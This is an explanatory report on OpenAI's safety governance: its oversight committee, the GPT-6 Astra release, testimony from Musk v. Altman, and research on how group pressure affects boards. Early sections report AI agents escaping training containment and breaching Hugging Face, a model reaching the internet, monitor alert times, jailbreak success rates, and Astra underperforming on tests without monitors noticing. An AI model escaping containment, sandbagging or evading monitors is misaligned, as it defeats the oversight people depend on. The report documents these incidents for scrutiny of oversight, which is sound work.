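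OpenAI's staff should now learn of such an escape much sooner. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents got out in the recording and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. These times are for alerting employees, and OpenAI is not known to have set a time limit for telling the SSC.

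### Who decided on Astra and its successor?

OpenAI made several major safety decisions in the ten weeks after the attack. It paused some training for two weeks and held back its larger training runs for longer, restarting the biggest on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The launch began two days later. OpenAI had earlier slowed the release to add safety tests, and it limited the most powerful hacking features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

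OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we". Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, names the person who approved the release or mentions the SSC. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. The SSC was probably briefed, since OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief it on every major release. No public evidence shows whether its members approved Astra, asked for changes or had the right to vote on it.

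If they did review it, they would have had plenty to discuss. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model, leaving OpenAI's filters and account checks to stop them. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

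But OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI stressed that Astra was following instructions and that it broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. A director could reasonably have approved the release on this evidence, though a more cautious one might have asked how far to trust good test results from a model that can hide what it is doing.

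The directors also had no published standard to apply. The 2025 framework contained no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. LASST and Encode object that OpenAI designated Astra as Critical without adding them, and improvised its protections instead. OpenAI had said on 18 August that it would update the framework, and it slowed its training in the meantime.

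On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

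Jain gave the reason for the decision but did not say who made it. Managers may have stopped the model before it reached the SSC, perhaps because they expected a refusal, or the SSC may have refused it or kept asking for data. A committee with real power may seldom need to use it, because managers prepare for its questions and drop the models they expect it to reject. A committee that everyone ignored would look much the same from outside, and only internal records could show the difference.

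Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not name the person who made this decision either.

### Overlapping boards, missing staff and an unpublished mandate

When LASST and Encode published their report in September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors. All except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that the Foundation is supposed to control. If the SSC still had the same four members, three of them were overseeing a company they also helped direct.

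Not For Private Gain also found that six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, D'Angelo, sits on the SSC and runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major OpenAI customer. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreements, adds that he has a personal stake in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

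One argument for overlapping boards is that directors who sit on both hear about the company's plans early and can raise safety problems before managers have committed to a launch date. The agreements also require these directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions, so in theory their two roles do not conflict. But a launch date is both a commercial and a safety question, and OpenAI has not explained how it separates the two.

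LASST and Encode found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive six months later. Without their own staff, the SSC's part-time members have to rely on the company's managers and researchers to tell them which questions to ask.

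OpenAI is not known to have answered the report point by point. Its closest public answer on staffing came earlier, when Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". On this view, the SSC doesn't need a separate team because the experts already work for the company, which must lend staff to the Foundation when it reasonably needs them. But borrowed employees would be checking their own managers, who could later decide their pay and promotion.

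The third criticism is that OpenAI has not published the unanimous written consent in which the Foundation's board set out the SSC's authority. LASST and Encode want it released because it would show how far that authority extends. It might also specify how many members must take part in a decision and whether the chair alone can order a halt in an emergency.

### Paul Christiano's seat

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. He joined the committee after Astra launched, so he had no vote on the launch.

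Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. The difference matters because the attorneys general had required the Foundation to have a second director, besides Kolter, who was not on the company's board. Christiano filled that seat about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

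His arrival makes more difference on the SSC, which is much smaller. If nobody else has left, it now has five members, three of whom sit on both boards. Under a simple majority rule, Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade one of those three to delay a model.

According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself, as a senior technical adviser to the government, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The announcement lists no restrictions on his SSC work. The recusal prevents him from testing a company for the government while he helps to oversee it, but the government also loses his expertise in testing every other company's models. The announcement does not explain how he will treat any confidential information about competitors that he learned in his government job.

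In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that people could permanently lose control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. He asked the world to judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the SSC has so far given outsiders very little to verify.

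### A letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the SSC, to the staff's Safety Advisory Group and to the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

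They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to avoid changes that would make its models harder to monitor, and to write clear rules for working with other organisations. They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff.

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators after the Hugging Face incident, and the three wrote that he had tried to follow rules the company was still developing. Balesni had discussed safety commitments with people at other companies and, according to the letter, had coordinated this work with OpenAI's directors and senior executives. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she had reported the mistake within minutes. All three denied leaking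 information to the press about a new model design.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", Financial Express reported. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details. They denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising them.

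Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers had an interest in defending their conduct, and OpenAI published neither its findings nor its evidence. The accounts are also partly compatible, since people can break a new or unclear confidentiality rule in good faith.

However it began, the dispute matters to the SSC because a committee without its own staff depends on regular contact with the company's safety researchers. If researchers think they could be fired for a misjudged email or call, they may tell directors less. OpenAI's concern is also fair, because managers will share less with safety researchers they cannot trust with secrets. The SSC could examine the investigation file itself and tell employees whether it agreed with the outcome, without making the details public. The committee is not known to have replied publicly.

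OpenAI did meet the researchers' first request through its November agreements with four outside evaluators, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The letter may have had little influence on these agreements, since Altman had promised such access in September and OpenAI was already finalising the contracts when it answered the researchers.

### The missing annual report

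OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. The first year ended in late October 2026. OpenAI is not known to have published the report by early December, so there is no official account of what the SSC did that year.

LASST and Encode want the report to cover when and how the committee delayed models, how the company informed it of safety incidents, and how much money and staff the committee received. They ask for numbers so readers can compare one year with the next. OpenAI might not include any of this. The agreements require the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, which the company could try to do by describing its products and the Foundation's grants.

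The attorneys general don't have to wait for it. Under the agreements, they meet OpenAI's leaders regularly, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Bonta has also sent OpenAI subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence. According to his complaint, OpenAI responded with some public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

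## How do informal conversations get round a formal review?

People can get round a formal review without openly defying it by starting before the reviewers meet, saying that the review does not apply, or telling the reviewers less than they need to know. Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* described all of these at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. Like Sam Altman, the chief executive, the directors who dismissed him in November 2023 used informal deliberation, meaning discussion that shapes a decision outside the meeting or procedure meant to make it. They prepared their decision in private, and staff and investors reversed it within days.

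Elon Musk had accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors or resolve questions about AI safety at OpenAI, because the jury wasn't asked to decide those issues.

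Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, now runs a rival company. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded another rival but still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. Altman was defending his reputation and his job. But they all spoke under oath, and some of what they described also appears in messages from the time.

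### A test in India

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that was supposed to review models before release. Microsoft had obtained the right in 2021 to build products on OpenAI's models, so the review requirement had to work in two companies with different managers and launch dates.

A test of GPT-4 in India began before the DSB had reviewed the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, who used to work on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury about the test. The New York Times had reported in 2024 that Microsoft ran it in its search engine, Bing. No written or spoken waiver of the review is publicly known.

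McCauley's complaint was that Altman did not tell the board about the test afterwards. In a deposition (sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial), she agreed that this was one of the incidents that led the board to dismiss him, Heath (2026) reported in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Her account implies that the directors learned of the test from someone else, but it does not show that Altman ordered the test or knew about it when it began.

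Altman's answer covered his dealings with the directors in general. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings".

A review might not have found anything. According to Lopatto (2026), Toner testified that there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, and she described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But even if the methods are crude, it matters whether the review comes before the launch. A committee can object before a launch by asking for a delay, whereas afterwards its members have to ask two companies to withdraw something people are already using. The lack of visible harm so far then becomes an argument for leaving it alone.

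### An exemption by word of mouth

The best-documented case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel (its most senior lawyer). She testified that his account did not match Altman's, and she sent the model to the DSB.

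The written evidence is mainly screenshots that Murati collected. Sutskever put them in a memo to three directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. McCauley confirmed that she had seen screenshots to that effect. No written opinion from the legal department exempting the model has become public.

Sutskever's memo adds little to Murati's own testimony, because he was repeating what she had told him. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he told OpenAI's lawyer that he had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He also said he could not remember whether Kwon was still general counsel at the time.

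In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. But if Murati's account is right, the model did go to review. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, had no role in establishing the facts he was asked to assume.

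What Altman told Murati could have been an honest mistake. A lawyer might have said that the law did not require a review, and Altman might have taken this to mean that the company's own rule did not require one either. Someone might also have thought the earlier review of GPT-4 covered a faster version of the same model, and letting one review cover both might even be a sensible policy.

An oral exemption is still dangerous because the chief executive can give one in a sentence, while an employee who doubts it has to question the chief executive's word. Murati was senior enough to call Kwon, but a junior engineer who heard the same thing would probably have carried on with the launch. If the DSB had accepted exemptions only in writing from the legal department, Altman would have had to ask Kwon for one, and the disagreement would have come out before anyone relied on the exemption.

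### What the directors did not know

The DSB had a rule about reviewing models, but the board relied more on trust to get the information it needed. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could work only if its leaders kept the directors informed. She and Toner described several occasions when they thought Altman had not kept them informed.

| Subject | What Altman said or left out, by the directors' account | How the gap came to light |
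|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | He did not tell the board beforehand | Toner said the directors learned of it on Twitter |
| Three additions to GPT-4, winter 2022 | He said the DSB had approved all three | Toner later learned that it had approved only one |
| OpenAI's startup investment fund | He did not say that he owned it | Director Adam D'Angelo heard questions about the fund at a dinner and emailed the board |
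| Toner's seat on the board, 2023 | He said McCauley thought Toner should leave | McCauley testified that this misrepresented her |

Toner had made the point about Twitter publicly in a 2024 interview, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The claim about the three additions also appears in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey.

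These items differ in seriousness. No known rule required Altman to tell the board about a launch, and OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview without expecting it to be so successful. The investment fund was more awkward, because Altman held his board seat as an independent director, which according to Toner meant that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. If the directors' account is accurate, the statement about the three additions matters most for safety, because a board that hears that reviewers have approved a feature has no reason to ask questions, though it might have asked some if it had heard nothing.

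McCauley's list needs some care as evidence because the wording was largely a lawyer's. He described each incident and she mostly answered "yes". The judge reminded the jury that lawyers' questions are not facts. Her answers show that the incidents contributed to her loss of trust, but give little detail about what Altman said or why.

On the witness stand, Altman disagreed with Molo's description of this testimony and asked to see it. He said there had clearly been "a breakdown of trust" and a large difference of opinion between him and the board. He also called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

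Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run, which Sutskever regarded as lying. But TechCrunch also reported complaints that Altman avoided conflict as a manager, which suggests another explanation. A manager who dislikes arguments may tell each person roughly what they hope to hear, without planning to deceive anyone.

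Whatever the motive, private conversations make it hard to find differences in what board members were told. Suppose a chief executive speaks separately to the other five members of a six-person board. Any two of them could have heard different things, so ten pairs might need to compare notes. If the chief executive instead sends one message to all five, they can all see the same words and quote them later. A shared message matters most for claims about other people's views. McCauley, for example, could correct what Altman had said about her only after she learned that he had said it.

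### A decision that nobody voted on

The board also spent months in 2023 failing to choose a director with expertise in AI safety. The candidates included Paul Christiano, who did not join until September 2026. Toner testified that Altman had delayed the process and contributed to a deadlock. She said he generally proposed people with more of a background in commercial startups.

Altman may have thought that the board needed more business experience. But a chief executive who doubts a candidate can keep suggesting alternatives, and if the board never votes, the seat stays empty and nobody has to give reasons for rejecting the candidate.

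In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors to suggest that D'Angelo should leave. D'Angelo's company, Quora, also used competitors' models in its chatbot product. According to Toner, the directors had already discussed conflicts of interest in detail and had decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training competing advanced models. Quora was not training any. When she pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

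Toner called Altman, who agreed to raise the problem with D'Angelo first. She testified that she later learned he had never tried to resolve it. She came to believe that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active in overseeing them.

Her inference is plausible, but the conflict was real enough for advocacy groups to criticise D'Angelo's commercial ties again in 2026. The directors' standard came out of their discussions and not from an agreed text, so Altman could say that the conflict had "grown too large" and Toner could say that it fell outside the standard. With an agreed text, the directors would still have disagreed about D'Angelo, but they could have argued about whether the rule was right instead of what it was.

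### Four signatures

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before November 2023. He testified that he had been waiting for a majority of the directors to no longer be "obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors left in 2023 for different reasons, leaving six: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo.

Sutskever took his concerns to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, the three board members who did not work at the company. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to the three by disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also feared leaks. He wrote a second memo about Brockman and sent it to the board too.

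The secrecy was meant to stop Altman from putting pressure on witnesses or directors, but it also meant that nobody checked the accusations with the people who could contradict them. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. Some of his claims, including ones about how Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, came from conversations with her. He did not check them with the people involved, saying "It didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they had. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should be investigated further.

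The directors had other sources. They had seen some of the incidents themselves, and Toner testified that Murati's conversations with them were a significant factor in the decision. Sutskever has not said that he learned anything that changed his view of Altman, but he thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

*Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reported that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document on 16 November 2023 that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The four were a majority of the six directors, which is normally enough at a properly called meeting. Without a meeting, Delaware law normally requires every director to sign a written consent, so four signatures would probably not have been enough.

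The board announced the decision the next day and gave Altman's lack of candour with the directors as its only reason. Two days later, it added in a second statement that his conduct and lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The board did not tell employees about the India test, GPT-4 Turbo or the investment fund in either statement. The directors may have been protecting Murati and Sutskever as sources, or worrying about a lawsuit. But employees had to choose sides without knowing the case against Altman, and much of the detail in McCauley's deposition became public only in January 2026.

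### How staff and investors reversed the vote

The directors' legal powers were little help, because the people whose cooperation they needed were organising elsewhere.

| Date in November 2023 | What the board did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (Friday) | Announced that it had dismissed Altman | Murati became interim chief executive |
| 18 (Saturday) | Heard a proposal to merge with Anthropic at about this time | Staff and executives pressed for Altman's return |
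| 19 (Sunday) | Said it stood by its decision, and chose Emmett Shear as the next interim chief executive | Altman and Murati began exchanging 78 text messages over 14 hours |
| 20 (Monday) | Came under pressure to resign | More than 750 employees signed a letter within days; Sutskever signed too |
| 21 (Tuesday) | Agreed to restore Altman | Most of the directors who had removed him prepared to leave |

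Calls to employees began soon after the dismissal. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling people there had been "an evil coup". The directors had prepared for secrecy but had no comparable campaign to explain their decision. Sutskever had not expected staff to "feel strongly either way".

The board also lost the support of Murati, whom it had chosen as interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would continue in the role. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself by telling employees that her own concerns had contributed to the decision. Instead, Murati discussed Altman's return with him and with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was the first to sign the employees' letter. In her deposition she described her criticisms of Altman as "completely management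 related", so she may never have thought they justified dismissing him.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella offered to hire all the employees to work under Altman, and they threatened in their letter to accept. A mass resignation could have cost employees with valuable shares a lot of money, but Microsoft was discussing compensating them. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's.

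We cannot infer from the number of signatures how many employees thought the directors' accusations were false. Campbell signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety. Sutskever withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". An employee with the same fear could have signed even if they believed everything in his memo.

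Sutskever testified that when executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy the company and so defeat its mission, Toner replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was defensible as a statement about a nonprofit's purpose, because the directors' duty was to the mission and the company was a means to it. But the directors needed the executives to carry out any plan, and the executives had just heard that a director might accept the end of their company. The brief talks with Anthropic had the same weakness. Sutskever opposed a merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, but the idea soon ran into practical obstacles.

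Toner also accused a company lawyer of trying to intimidate her after the dismissal, Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*. Warning directors about their legal risks may be an ordinary part of a lawyer's job, even if the warning also helps one side.

The directors agreed to restore Altman without having to overturn the vote, and McCauley and Toner resigned. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust and that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

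That conclusion is hard to compare with McCauley's testimony, which included three incidents involving DSB review. A director might dismiss a chief executive for being unreliable about safety reviews without believing that any particular product was unsafe. McCauley also doubted that Taylor could be impartial towards Altman, and recalled that Taylor had once raised his own long connection with Altman as a concern. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence.

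### Freeman's argument about unwritten rules

*The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay by the American feminist Jo Freeman that began as a talk in 1970, explains how a group can have powerful leaders it never chose. Freeman was writing about women's liberation groups that had rejected formal leadership as oppressive. She argued that any group that lasts will develop a structure, whether or not its members want one. Some members are friends and talk between meetings. They hear news first, trust each other's judgment and often arrive at meetings with their minds made up.

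These people are not necessarily plotting anything, but the group did not give them their power, so it has no procedure for taking it away. Newcomers cannot object to a rule they have never heard of, and may conclude that they are bad at persuading people. Freeman wanted groups to write down their rules, assign authority to particular people, hold them responsible and share information widely.

OpenAI had a chief executive, a board and the DSB, so it was not structureless. Her argument applies best to the gaps between the three. If everyone knows that a model needs review but only a few people know who can exempt it, those few control the exemption. If directors are entitled to oversee launches but nobody has written down which launches they must hear about, the person who prepares the agenda decides which ones they hear about. An employee could read every published rule at such a company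 and still not know how to stop a release.

Freeman's remedies would have helped less in the crisis of November 2023. The four directors had formal authority and a signed decision, but Altman had close relationships with employees, executives and Microsoft. Freeman explains how a group can lose control of such influence. Written rules could not have made 750 employees willing to work for someone else, though an earlier and better-documented investigation might have persuaded some of them.

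### What private conversations do well

People discovered several of the gaps at OpenAI through private conversations. D'Angelo learned of the questions about Altman's fund at a dinner, and Murati learned of the disagreement over GPT-4 Turbo from talking to Kwon. These problems might have lasted longer if everyone had waited for the next meeting or a formal report.

People can be franker when nobody is taking notes. An engineer may tell a director that a test looks weak, but not write that in a document their manager will read. A director can ask a basic question without embarrassment, or drop a bad idea before having to defend it in public. Sutskever would probably not have taken his concerns to a full board meeting with Altman in the room.

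Informal conversations are also faster. When a model is behaving dangerously, an engineer should call whoever can shut it down and write the report later. Even for a planned release, a short conversation can clear up a misunderstanding that might otherwise take a week of formal correspondence. Freeman accepted that informal groups could work well if they were small, had a specific task, communicated constantly and did not depend on specialists. Those conditions may hold for a team fixing a software fault, but not for a release decision that involves engineers, lawyers, executives, part-time directors and a commercial partner.

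In September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal, Murati had suggested a workable way to separate questions about projects from changes to them, in a document that she apparently shared with Altman. She complained that "constant panic" around projects, people and goals was creating "chaos and churn". She wanted him to come directly to her when he was unsure how a project was going and ask until he understood, but to use official channels if he wanted to change something.

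## How does repeated pressure change a committee's answer?

Managers who want a launch can ask again after a committee has refused. Persistent influence is pressure that the same person or group repeats until the answer changes. Unlike the private conversations at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, it doesn't need to be secret, and each request may be reasonable on its own. Psychologists have studied several ways it could affect a group, and economists have studied when a company does better to stop listening to repeated requests.

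### One voice heard several times

A director who hears the same opinion from one manager three times may start to think that many people in the company hold it. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments that tested this. In one, 177 students read comments supposedly made by New Jersey homeowners in a discussion about whether the state should preserve open land. Each student read one comment in favour, three from different people, or three from the same man, and then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed.

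The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after Jim's three and 72% after comments from three people. Jim's repetition therefore produced about 60% of the increase that two more supporters would have produced. Weaver and colleagues report that one person's repetition had on average 90% of the influence of three people, but this figure seems to compare the whole estimates. In this experiment, a single comment already produced 79% of the three-person estimate, so the increase is a better measure of what repetition adds.

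Another of the experiments was closer to a company decision. Sixty students imagined being consultants advising the music company Napster on whether to hire a chief executive from outside. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to recommend an outsider averaged 3.45 after one comment in favour from an employee, and 4.55 after three comments, whether from three employees or from one.

When the researchers printed one person's email three times on the same page, students' estimates of support for its view rose from 38% to 44%, even among those who knew they were looking at copies. Weaver and colleagues favour an explanation based on familiarity, in which a repeated opinion comes to mind more easily and people take that ease as a sign that they have heard it from many sources.

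Knowing the group protects people from this mistake, but perhaps not for long. Repetition raised students' estimates for an invented Belgian party from 43% to 63%, but had no effect on their estimates of what Republicans thought about abortion, a subject they already knew something about. In the last experiment, Princeton students judged what their fellow students thought about adding professional schools. One student's repetition didn't affect their estimates if they answered at once, but it did after they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated article. Directors know their company better than those students knew Belgian politics, but they may vote weeks after a manager's call.

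Repetition can also make a claim seem truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a small effect of 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for bias in the smaller studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones. People can resist this effect when they have reason to distrust the source. In an experiment with 4,947 participants, *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* found a much smaller effect when most of the statements were false, and most people in that condition showed none. A board that checks managers' claims and records which ones were wrong should therefore be less swayed by repetition.

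Conner's *The Sound of One Trap Flapping* reports Weaver's advice that decision-makers should not assume a message is popular because it is familiar. A committee could apply this by recording how many different people support a request and asking some of those who have not spoken for their views.

### A few people who never waver

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues studied what happens when a minority keeps giving the same answer. They showed groups of six people 36 blue slides and asked them to name the colour. Two members of each group worked for the researchers. According to a teaching summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969) Influence of a Consistent Minority*, the other four called the slides green in 8.42% of their answers when these two said "green" every time, but in only 1.25% when the two said it for 24 of the slides.

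Consistency therefore mattered, although more than nine in ten answers remained correct. An effect of that size could still decide a close vote. Suppose two members of a committee of five always favour a launch and the other three oppose it. If each opponent independently had an 8.42% chance of changing sides, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9158³, or about 23%, and one switch would give the launch a majority. Naming a colour is very different from voting on a model, so this only illustrates how a small effect on individuals can become a larger one on a decision.

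Moscovici later argued that minorities change what people privately believe, while majorities mainly get them to comply outwardly. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) showed people a blue slide, removed it, and asked what colour they then saw on a white screen. They found that this afterimage changed when a minority had called the slide green. Other researchers failed to repeat the result. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* reports similar shifts with a majority and a minority, which suggests that the shifts came from people looking harder at the slides.

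In a 1994 meta-analysis of experiments on minority influence, Wendy Wood and colleagues found that minorities had more influence when they were consistent, and that this influence appeared more in indirect and private measures than in what people said publicly. If this holds for directors, members might leave a meeting with their votes unchanged but their confidence weakened, giving the next request a better chance of success.

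However, a minority that never compromises can fail to persuade. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists both consistency and flexibility among the things that help a minority, and describes a lone dissenter who had no effect when he refused to change his position but swayed the majority when he compromised. A manager who proposes a slightly smaller launch each time may be more persuasive than one who repeats the same demand.

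### Facts that only one member knows

Repeated briefings also influence which facts a committee discusses. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two candidates each had four good and four bad.

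When every member read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the students in each group together had enough information to see that A was best and knew that others might have different information.

Discussion often made the problem worse. In one version of the experiment, where the information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Students tended to argue for the candidate they already preferred, and facts that everyone knew had more chances to come up. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴),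 compared with 30% for a fact known to only one.

A company's board faces the same problem if all its directors have read the managers' slides and one has also heard from an engineer that the testers used weak tools. Each new briefing reminds everyone of the case for launch. Only one director knows about the engineer's warning, and that director has to remember it, think it important and find a moment to raise it.

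Later research supports the basic result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from 25 years and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members knew everything. Groups tended to decide better when they brought up more of the unshared information. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that the quality of a group's choice depended only on how much unshared information it discussed, and that repeating the shared facts did not help.

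Even when every fact is discussed, a group may still choose badly, because people give more weight to facts that support the choice they came in with. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict than groups that discussed freely, and that conflict could make a decision harder to carry out. As a less confrontational method, each director could write down, before the meeting, anything they know that is missing from the managers' papers.

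### How closely do these groups resemble a board?

Most of the people in these experiments were students making a single judgment with nothing at stake. Directors have experience, legal duties and access to advisers, and they can postpone a decision until they have seen more evidence. They also know each other. *Group composition and decision making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale) found that groups of strangers were best at identifying a crime suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups with members who knew each other did better when each person had different clues. This suggests that the results for groups of strangers may overstate how badly boards share information.

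Other differences make boards more vulnerable. The managers who prepare a board's papers may want a particular answer, whereas the researchers who chose what the students read had no product to launch. A chief executive may be able to lobby a director by telephone before a decision and threaten the director's seat, but nobody did either to the students. The students also had no launch date to meet and no financial stake in the candidate.

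Weaver and colleagues mostly measured what people thought others believed, which is only one influence on a vote. They cite an earlier experiment by Harkins and Petty in which three arguments from one person persuaded students no more than a single argument did. The experiments give good reason to expect these errors in a boardroom, but a company cannot use their percentages to predict how often its own committee will make them.

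### Why listening less can pay

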